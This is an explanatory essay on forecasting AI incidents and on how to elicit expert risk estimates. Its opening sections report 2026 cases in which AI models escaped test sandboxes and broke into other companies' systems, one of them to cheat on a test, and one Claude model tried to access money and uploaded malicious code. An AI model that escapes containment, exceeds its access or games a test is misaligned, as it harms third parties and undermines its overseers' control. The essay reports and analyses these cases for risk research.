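OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a test. Fortune (2026) reports that one of them, an unreleased model, had escaped from OpenAI's sandboxes in other tests without entering another company's systems. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

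Anthropic then checked its own records. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* says that several Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, as early as April, without anyone noticing. One of them tried to access money without permission and uploaded malicious code to a software repository. By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) says it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. It judged that they had recklessly discounted signs that the systems were real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done.

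Meta's model had also broken into another company during a test, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026). *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported three such break-ins by a Google model. In another incident at OpenAI, a research model gained limited internet access, and the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, November 2026).

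The disclosed damage was small, but these events count as incidents under the OECD's narrower definition, which requires actual harm. The OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) treats the unauthorised access itself as harm to property and security. An expert forecasting the number of AI incidents in 2026 would therefore have had to allow for accidents in companies' own tests.

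### Did anyone put a probability on them?

Hardly anyone predicted that Claude models would be gaining unauthorised access to systems outside their designated environment by April 2026. The closest dated forecast is a Metaculus question opened on 9 May 2025, *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025). The median of its 14 forecasters was July 2028, and they gave only a one in four chance that it would happen before the end of January 2027. The forecast therefore implied a chance of less than 25 percent that it would happen by April 2026, and probably a good deal less, since the end of January 2027 was still nine months away.

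This looks like a miss in the usual direction, but it is a single forecast by 14 people. Their estimates also shifted, and at another time the median was June 2029. The question's title fits the 2026 events, although its detailed criteria might exclude some of them. Metaculus users did expect such an event, but later than it happened. They gave a 95 percent chance that an AI would be reported to have independently gained unauthorised access to another computer system before 2033.

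On 9 December 2024, in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), 29 forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that such a report would appear before 2025. None did, but this earlier question was easier because the forecast covered only about three weeks.

Several people did describe this sort of event in advance without giving it a probability. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to write software, and a later model has the skills to break into servers and copy itself if it ever escapes. FutureSearch, a company whose forecasters had contributed more cautious estimates to the project, later reviewed the scenario. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes the parallels as unnerving but notes that a story is hard to score for accuracy, because nobody can say how many of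 its details had to come true.

Vague predictions are also hard to score. The *Forbes* writer Rob Toews predicted that 2025 would bring the first real AI safety incident, probably one that people would catch before it did any harm. On the prediction market Manifold, traders in *The first real AI safety incident will occur* put the chance that *Forbes* would later judge him right at 48 percent. One trader said he would bet it down to 20 percent if the outcome didn't depend on the author's own assessment.

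After the event, some researchers argued that it should not have been a surprise. In Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the next day, a researcher pointed to several tests in which the newest models had already broken into realistic networks. The UK's AI Security Institute had also reported that a model accidentally given an impossible task tried to get into the testing system itself. On this account, the details would have been hard to foresee, but the ability was plain. That is a fair point about ability, but whether a model would use it against a stranger's computer during a routine test is a different question, and Epoch AI doesn't say what probability anyone should have given it.

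Large surveys covered a different kind of event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a survey that closed on 10 June, about six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. The survey's question on harmful events counted only those that caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

To get the timing right, forecasters would also have needed to know how many tests companies would run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company would have a 19 percent chance of at least one break-in over 10,000 tests and a 95 percent chance over 141,006. These figures assume the runs were independent, which they weren't, because a single set-up mistake can expose many runs at once. But they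 show why an expert who correctly thought any given test was very safe could still have been badly wrong about the year a break-in would happen.

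## What do experts now forecast about AI incidents, and do the same biases show?

In the summer of 2026, two expert panels published estimates of serious harm from AI that are hard to reconcile. One implied a chance of about 16 percent that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. The other gave a 21.5 percent chance, by 2030, to a single kind of catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths or the same $100 billion. A larger disaster can't be more likely in less time than a smaller one, so either the panels disagree or they answered different questions.

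### An event that kills 50 people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the first panel and surveys it monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that it has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In May and June 2026 the institute asked them how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent. Superforecasters said 70 percent and members of the public 35 percent.

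When the institute asked about timing, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25 percent chance that it will come by 2031. The institute states the condition "if it happens" only for 2035, but it very probably applies to both dates. Otherwise the experts would be putting the risk at 25 percent by 2031 and only 31 percent by 2035, which would mean that the danger suddenly fell after 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of the risk over time.

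| Implied chance of the event | By 2031 | By 2035 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 16% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 18% | 35% | 70% |

Fifty deaths is a low threshold, since many airliners carry more people than that. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Whether an incident counts will depend heavily on how directly the AI must cause the deaths. The AI Incident Database already lists a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part.

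The experts thought much larger disasters were far less likely. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, the median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and a 1 percent chance if it progresses rapidly. The chances of such a catastrophe by 2100 were 2 and 10 percent.

### Twenty-four risks, each with its own probability

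The second panel took part in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists rated only the risks they said they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

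For each risk, each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a whole civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity.

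| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, hacking or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that rushes unsafe systems to market | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

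Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported the first row as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". But a million deaths was only one of several outcomes that would count as catastrophic, and the panel gave no separate figure for deaths.

Nobody on the panel estimated the chance that at least one of these catastrophes will happen. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer that it is high, because the outcomes are probably linked. The individual figures do set limits on it, though. If we treat the panel's averages as one person's beliefs, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which is 21.5 percent. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

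1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁸ = 1 − 0.15 = 85 percent.

The five risks in the table would produce a 63 percent chance by themselves if they were independent.

If the risks are linked, the chance of at least one catastrophe can be much lower than if they were independent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI development goes badly wrong, and that each of the 18 catastrophes then has a 50 percent chance of happening but can't happen otherwise. Each still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now only about 20 percent. The panel's answers are therefore consistent with catastrophe being either unlikely or close to certain, and we could only learn which the experts had in mind by asking them directly for the chance of at least one.

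### Why the two panels differ

The 24 figures shouldn't be combined as if they were independent, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between companies is more a cause of disasters than a separate kind of disaster, so a rushed product used in a devastating cyberattack could count under three headings. But overlap can't explain why the largest single figure is so high. That figure alone exceeds what the first panel implied for a smaller event.

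Differences in what counts as harm probably explain part of it. The first panel forecast an event, while the second could include gradual or uncountable damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an expert may have focused on one kind of harm, and that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be better matched with 100 million deaths than with one million.

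Cybercrime shows how gradual damage could qualify as a catastrophe. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, puts the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the central estimate, AI would add $100 billion in losses if it raised them by only 20 percent for one year or kept them 4 percent higher for five. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a technical report on the same estimate, notes that this damage comes from many separate incidents, while companies' safety rules usually look for one large event. An expert who added up the extra fraud could reasonably expect a "catastrophe" by 2030 that would not count as an event under the first panel's question.

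The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about harm to democracy, using a question whose outcome can be checked. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classes only two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight would also be classed as authoritarian by 2040. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave an 18 percent chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power by 2030. The two questions cover different things, but there is no agreed way to tell whether the second outcome has happened.

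The forecasts also depend on how each team summarised its panel. The institute reports the median expert, whereas Saeri and colleagues report the average. If seven experts out of ten put the risk at 5 percent and three put it at 60 percent, the median is 5 percent and the average is 21.5 percent. The panel's real answers may have been much less lopsided, but Saeri and colleagues say that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. In the first panel, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in the 2025 forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

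Some of the gap may come from who answered. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other respondents seem to have come through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer to rate AI risks may be more worried than people who don't. Each respondent also rated only the risks closest to their own work. But specialists didn't always give the more alarming answer. When the whole panel picked its top concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth, but the people who knew that subject ranked it twentieth for severity.

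The answers may also be less careful because nobody will score them. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists who could tell 24 technical risks apart, and they acknowledge that these specialists have no record of accurate forecasts. The scale could also have affected the answers. An expert who had no idea what to say and split 100 points evenly over the five severity levels would give catastrophe 20 percent. The panel wasn't only doing that, because an even split gives an average severity of 3 and the top risks averaged about 3.5. But a pull towards an even split could still have raised the figures for unlikely outcomes. We have no test of whether this happened.

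These explanations are compatible, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. The simplest way to find out would be to put the institute's question to Saeri and colleagues' panel. MIT's website presents *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* under the headline that 18 of the 24 risk areas "carry" at least a 10 percent probability. The full paper more cautiously describes the same numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

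### What incident databases can check

Records of past incidents could show whether smaller harms are becoming more common, though they can't test a forecast of a million deaths. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans news in many languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

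Researchers have fitted a Poisson regression to the AI Incident Database and projected 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030. A Poisson regression is a standard model for counts, in which the expected number of incidents in year *t* takes a form such as

exp(*a* + *bt* + *c* × max(0, *t* − 2021)).

The exponential makes the expected count grow by a fixed percentage each year, and the last term lets that percentage change after 2021, when the counts began to climb quickly. The model also gives recent years more weight, and the researchers simulated many versions of it to produce a range. Growth of 6 to 11 times over the five years from 2025 is equivalent to 43 to 62 percent a year. The actual rise from 2024 to 2025 was 55 percent.

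The model's record so far is mixed. The researchers fitted it only to earlier years, predicted the incident counts for 2022 to 2024, and compared the results with a simple rule that carries the recent average forward. The model didn't beat the rule every year, but it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The researchers argue that catching a surge is worth some extra error in calm years. That preference is reasonable, but it makes the case for the model depend heavily on one year. They also used the errors from this test to set the width of the model's range, so the test can't independently show that the range is right.

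The model also assumes that incidents are independent and that growth won't level off. If incidents were independent, a year with 550 expected incidents would usually have between about 525 and 575. Real counts vary more, partly because they depend on the people who compile them, and one person compiled about half of the reports in the database.

Daniel Atherton's quarterly roundups show how much incident counts depend on the editors. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025. The next three roundups listed 108, 109 and 148, for a total of 466 in the year to the end of July 2026. This rise doesn't necessarily mean that incidents became more frequent, because the roundups date entries by when editors added them. At least 45 of the latest 148 incidents happened before 2026, including one in 2020. About 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than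 two million people, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched for earlier cases. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face came too late in July for the latest roundup.

Editors also keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes. A forecast of the 2026 total must therefore specify the date on which the total will be counted. Economists have a similar problem when statisticians revise output figures, but those revisions are usually small compared with the changes in a growing incident database.

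Recorded incident counts are also far too low. Mengesha and colleagues say that public databases catch only a fraction of the harm, and that news coverage favours sudden, dramatic events over slow and scattered ones. As of May 2026, only the European Union and California legally required AI incidents to be reported, and their requirements were narrow. A New York law will follow in 2027. The New York and California laws cover only a handful of developers, and neither requires the reports to be public.

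A rise or fall in the incident count is therefore weak evidence about whether AI is becoming safer. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no agreement on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, and no widely adopted system for recording near misses. Without such a system, AI forecasters can't yet use near misses to estimate the risk of rare accidents, as nuclear engineers do.

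### Do AI experts herd?

Saeri and colleagues' procedure allowed experts to follow one another. After the first round, each expert saw charts of the others' answers and read their anonymous comments, which a language model had summarized. The experts could then change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 stayed for all three rounds.

The study did collect independent opinions, because the experts gave their first answers before seeing the group's. Anonymity also protected them from embarrassment over an unusual answer. Saeri and colleagues chose the method partly because they expected it to reduce pressure to conform. The best evidence against strong herding is that the experts still disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes at the end. That doesn't rule out a smaller drift towards the average, which can't be detected from the final numbers alone.

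A test would compare experts' forecasts across rounds. If those who started far from the average moved towards it, and those near it stayed put, the group's answers probably had some influence. Moving could still be sensible, as it can be for economists, and nobody can tell whether it made the forecasts less accurate until the outcomes are known.

Asking people to predict the group's opinion raises a different problem. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would pick a given scenario, and at first reported the answers as the scenario's probability. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes the mistake, and the institute promised to correct a related one in its report. An expert who thinks a scenario is likely but expects colleagues to doubt it should give a low answer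 to such a question. The forecast would then include the group's prejudices even if nobody was herding. The question about 50 deaths was about an event in the world, so it avoids this problem.

### Who pays for a false alarm?

An economist who would rather miss a recession along with everyone else than be alone in raising a false alarm has reason to stay quiet until a recession looks very likely. AI experts may face different penalties depending on where they work. Any claim about either group's motives is conjecture, because neither panel measured them.

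Staff at an AI company who publicly predict a disaster may hurt their employer and annoy their colleagues, so they could have reason to understate the risk. Safety researchers could have reason to overstate it, because their colleagues may forgive a false alarm more easily than a failure to warn, and their funding depends partly on other people thinking the danger is serious. Government officials could have reason to do either, since a false alarm can bring accusations of panic and a missed disaster can bring an inquiry. Before 2008, IMF staff were reluctant to criticise the governments of rich countries, but not all AI officials answer to the companies they watch.

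The mix of people on a panel therefore matters if these motives affect the answers. Of the 227 members of Saeri and colleagues' panel who gave an employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 for governments and nine for leading AI companies. About 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. Even if all nine company staff were among them, and had privately agreed with the others but answered zero, the average would have been less than two points too low, so company caution can't have changed that result much. Alarm among researchers could have changed it more, but we can't tell alarm from knowledge using the panel's answers alone.

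There is some evidence that professional interest isn't the main reason for the high figures. Superforecasters don't generally make their living from AI safety, yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey they gave a higher chance of a serious event than the experts did. In earlier work on extreme outcomes such as human extinction, domain experts were usually more alarmed than superforecasters. The superforecasters may have read the survey's low threshold literally and noticed how many kinds of accident would meet it.

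Both surveys also collected opinions in private, which should weaken any incentive to impress people. But economists on the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous panel apparently submit the same numbers they publish under their own names, and AI experts may do the same. Many Delphi panelists are listed as co-authors of the paper, although nobody can link them to particular answers.

Publicity can still distort what the rest of us hear, even if no expert exaggerates, because newspapers report some answers more than others. Journalists picked the highest of 24 figures for the headline, and an estimate of 5 percent would have attracted less attention.

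### Are they slow to revise?

Economists test for slow revision by checking whether one change to a forecast predicts the next. That takes at least three forecasts of the same outcome, made at different times. Experts in the Delphi study gave forecasts three times in three months, but they also saw new opinions in each round, so a change could reflect either news or the group's influence. Saeri and colleagues also filled in each expert's earlier answer to save time. This made keeping an answer easier than changing it, which could have produced slow revision even among experts willing to change their forecasts.

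Neither panel's forecasts reflect the test incidents of 2026, because both surveys closed before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A new survey would show how much the experts changed their forecasts, but one revision couldn't show whether they had changed them enough.

Forecasters slightly lowered their outbreak estimates after the laboratory trial with novices. This is the only direct evidence of how they revise their forecasts, and because it is a response to a single result, it is weak evidence of whether they are generally slow to revise them.

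The usual test for forecast smoothing could also mislead us here. Suppose an expert gives a 62 percent chance that a serious event will happen by 2050, including a 3 percent chance that it happens in the first year. If that year passes quietly, the correct forecast for the remaining period is (0.62 − 0.03) / 0.97, or about 61 percent. After another quiet year it should fall by about another point. A good forecaster would therefore make a series of small cuts, which would look like smoothing to anyone who examined only quiet years. Once the event happens, the forecast jumps to 100 percent. A fair test needs to include both quiet years and years when such events happen, and for serious AI harm researchers may have to wait a long time to have both.

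### Forecasts that will soon meet an outcome

Cybercrime losses will be an early test of whether expert forecasts about AI incidents show the same biases. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) for 2025, about twice the $10.3 billion reported for 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute has two sets of median expert forecasts, depending on how quickly AI progresses by 2030.

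| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| If growth since 2022 continued | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

The last row extends the 2022 to 2025 growth rate of about 27 percent a year. By 2031 it is above both median expert forecasts, so the experts expect growth to slow down even if AI progresses rapidly. They may be right, because fraud can't double every three years forever. But forecasters of AI capabilities and company revenue also tended to underestimate fast growth, and this is one of the few forecasts of harm where we can check for the same mistake. The experts do give a one in four chance that losses will reach $93 billion or more by 2031 if progress is rapid.

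The FBI usually publishes a year's total the following spring. A figure above $31 billion for 2026 would mean both median forecasts were too low, and one below $25 billion would mean both were too high. Anything in between will be hard to judge, because nobody will know until 2030 which scenario came true. The total also includes fraud that had nothing to do with AI and leaves out losses that victims never report, so it can be used to test the forecasts but not to measure how much AI contributed.

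The AI Incident Database will provide another check. If the Poisson model is right, and the growth it predicts is spread evenly over the years, the database should end up with roughly 520 to 585 incidents for 2026. Its editors will still be adding incidents from that year well into 2027.

The institute's experts also gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 percent chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute decided that this didn't count because the models had already been released. Forecasters who had expected governments to step in soon were right that the US government was willing to act, but the suspension won't count in their favor.

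## Which ways of asking experts make bad events harder to overlook?

Most forecasts of AI harm can't be checked yet, but researchers can change how they ask experts for them. Forecasters in other fields have developed methods that each target a particular fault, such as copying other people's answers or ignoring history. Many of these methods lead experts to give bad events higher probabilities, which reduces misses but can add false alarms.

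Suppose a panel considers 100 possible incidents, of which 10 will happen. The panel's Brier score, where lower is better, depends on how it answers.

| The panel's answers | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% for every incident | 0.093 |
| 10% for every incident | 0.090 |
| 20% for every incident | 0.100 |
| 30% for 20 incidents, six of which happen, and 5% for the rest, four of which happen | 0.080 |

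Raising every estimate from 5 to 10 percent helps a little, because the panel started too low. Raising them all to 20 percent makes them worse than they were at 5 percent. The largest gain comes from distinguishing the riskier cases from the rest. A method that only makes experts more worried therefore helps if they were too complacent, and nobody knows whether AI experts are.

### Several thresholds instead of one number

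A single growth forecast can hide a large risk of recession. Asking experts for the chance that output will fall at all, then the chance that it will fall by more than 2 percent, and so on, makes that risk explicit. For AI, the thresholds could be any harm outside the company, ten deaths, and a thousand deaths. The probability cannot rise with the threshold, so an interviewer can spot contradictory answers and ask about them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want AI risk assessments to produce claims of this kind, such as 90 percent confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if a model passes a given test score.

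The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about two thresholds, global catastrophe and human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Dividing the medians suggests that experts expected about 30 percent of catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters about 11 percent. Asking only about extinction would have shown the sixfold disagreement, but not that much of it was about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

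The lowest threshold in a survey also matters. The institute's 2026 survey started at 50 deaths, so it left out break-ins like OpenAI's. A lower threshold would have made experts consider such events, but they might still have judged them poorly, since the few Metaculus users who forecast something similar expected it to happen later than it did.

Asking about thresholds doesn't give forecasters information they lack, as the Philadelphia panel's weak year-ahead probabilities showed. Asking about more disasters may inflate the probabilities experts give, as asking about only one side of a question seems to have done with the security officials Friedman studied. Researchers can test for this by asking half the panel for the chance that the event will happen and the other half for the chance that it won't.

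### The base rate first

Experts who start with the details of a case may never ask how often such things happen, so the remedy is to make them answer that question first. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a typical instruction telling AI models to estimate the historical frequency of similar events before considering the details, then adjust it for the case at hand. Feynman reasoned this way about the Space Shuttle's rockets.

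The best evidence comes from a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics, described in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016). Forecasters who took a course of less than an hour that taught them to look for comparable past cases had Brier scores 6 to 11 percent better than those who did not. The course also taught several other habits, so the improvement can't all be attributed to base rates. For AI models, most changes to the question's wording made little difference, and mentioning base rates helped only slightly.

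Starting from a base rate can raise the estimate of an economist who ignores recessions and lower that of one who predicts them too often. But it works badly when a risk is growing quickly. For example, the average of the AI Incident Database's totals for 2024 and 2025 is little more than half of what the Poisson model projects for 2026. Experts also have to agree on what counts as a similar event, and for AI that choice can change the estimate a thousandfold. An interviewer should therefore ask each expert for their estimate and the past cases they based it on.

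### Private answers, discussion, and private answers again

Experts who hear a respected colleague's estimate first may copy it. If they never talk, they may misread the question or miss evidence that others have. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is designed to avoid both problems. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends recruiting 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. In the first round, the experts research and answer the questions without consulting one another.

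Each question about a quantity has four parts. In the example, the question is how many incidents from 2026 the AI Incident Database will list at the end of 2027, and the answers are invented.

| Question | Example answer | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest plausible number? | 400 | The expert has to consider extremes before settling on a figure |
| What is the highest plausible number? | 900 | The same, in the other direction |
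| What is your best guess? | 550 | It comes third so that the range isn't built around it |
| How confident are you that the truth lies in your range, from 50 to 100 percent? | 60% | Experts who choose their own confidence level tend to be less overconfident |

An analyst then converts everyone's range to the same confidence level, usually 80 or 90 percent, so that the experts can compare them. With a best guess *B*, a lowest value *L*, a highest value *U* and a stated confidence *C*, the range at confidence *S* is

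*B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C* to *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*.

The invented expert's 80 percent range runs from 350 to about 1,017. The conversion is rough, and experts can change their range in the second round if it doesn't match what they believe. When experts estimate the probability of a single event, the protocol drops the fourth question, because people struggle to say how confident they are in a probability.

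Next, the experts see a graph of everyone's answers, labelled with code names, and discuss the differences. A facilitator asks what could make the true figure very high or very low. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the analyst averages these second answers.

One group of experts estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, a survey would count on average in a two-minute tow along an Australian reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16, although all but one were 0.5 or less. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. The discussion corrected an extreme answer, but taking the median would also have removed most of that answer's effect.

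*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the method on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which could later be scored. The researchers randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, and 58 people completed both rounds. Of the 44 who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80 percent ranges contained the truth 69 percent of the time in the first round and 77 percent in the second. The typical group's error score was about a quarter lower than the typical individual's. Averaging the estimates of all 58 people was no more accurate than averaging those of a group of five to nine.

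The typical participant changed only three of the 13 best guesses, which suggests little herding. But Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so the improvement could have come from answering a second time, without any discussion. The questions also concerned things like water temperature and coral trout catches, where the true answer is rarely a disaster. The protocol probably reduces misses caused by misread questions or evidence that only one expert has, but it can't help if everybody lacks the same information.

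The protocol's designers advise against giving experts background data before the first round, because people tend to stay close to any number they see. That conflicts with giving everyone a base rate at the start. The two methods are compatible if each expert looks up a base rate alone and the group compares the rates in the discussion.

### Assuming that the disaster has happened

In a premortem, a group about to adopt a plan assumes that the plan has failed and lists the reasons. This counters optimism by giving doubters permission to speak and making the others look for weaknesses. *The premortem* quotes the usual claim for the method, that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

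The claim refers to experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), which don't support the word "correctly" because participants explained imagined events that had no real causes to identify. They gave longer and more concrete explanations when told that an event had definitely happened than when told that it might. Whether the event was set in the past or the future made little difference.

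Later studies tested the premortem on plans. Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a swine flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing either its pros and cons or only its cons. In *Improving Planning* (2017), 52 army cadets working in teams committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they had planned with a premortem than with the standard military method, and planning took no longer. In a second experiment with 72 people, the premortem did not produce significantly more reasons or solutions than asking for the worst case.

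These results suggest that premortems can improve plans, but they don't show that premortems make probability estimates more accurate. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would succeed in the laboratory trial, so imagining a novice who had succeeded would probably have made their forecasts worse.

A premortem used alone to set probabilities is likely to raise them all and add false alarms. Having experts explain the opposite outcome too can limit this. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* includes a prompt to describe the chain of events that led to an outcome and the chain that prevented it. A premortem is also useful for finding scenarios that nobody had considered, which a panel can then rate separately.

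### Very small probabilities

People find it hard to tell a risk of 0.01 percent from one of 0.001 percent, and the format of a number changes how large it seems. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a 5 percent chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance, although the two are equal. It recommends giving both formats and not comparing "1 in X" risks that have different denominators.

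The answer format can also change experts' own estimates. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader pointed out that members of the public put the chance of human extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds than in percentages. Someone who wants to say "extremely unlikely" may choose 1 percent on one scale and one in a million on the other. The examples given with the question may also have influenced the answers. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but said that forecasting low probabilities was "very little studied".

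Comparisons with familiar risks can help experts choose a scale. Another commenter put the lifetime chance of dying in a car accident at 1 in 100, and of dying from lightning at about 1 in 300,000. An expert who places the chance of an AI disaster between the two still leaves a range of about 3,000-fold, but further comparisons could narrow it. Answers may, however, drift towards whichever examples the interviewer chooses.

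Very small numbers that come from a calculation have another weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the probability of the event if the argument behind it is right. The full probability is

P(event) = P(event if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(event if it is wrong) × P(wrong).

Asking experts how likely their argument is to be wrong corrects the most extreme reassurances, such as those of the reactor makers, and hardly changes moderate estimates. For example, a calculation might put the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total chance is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Asking this question should reduce misses without adding many false alarms, although the chance of a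 flaw is itself a guess.

### Breaking a cyberattack into steps

Experts may find several small questions easier than one large one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used this idea to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

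In an invented example, 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5 percent of the time and do $250,000 of damage per success, for a total of $25 million a year. AI then raises these figures to 120 groups, 30 attempts, 8 percent and $300,000. None of them rises by more than 60 percent, but the total more than triples, to about $86 million. An expert asked only for the total might easily miss that increase.

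Murray and colleagues further split the chance of success into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts estimated the chance of each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. This makes them less likely to treat linked events as independent, the mistake made in the calculation about Fukushima's generators. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers described the hardest task on a hacking test that a hypothetical model could solve, and asked the experts what attackers could do with that model.

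The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. They followed the IDEA protocol, with two private rounds of estimates and an online discussion led by superforecasters. The full set of questions would have required 50 estimates per person, each with a range and reasons, so the researchers left out steps that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time.

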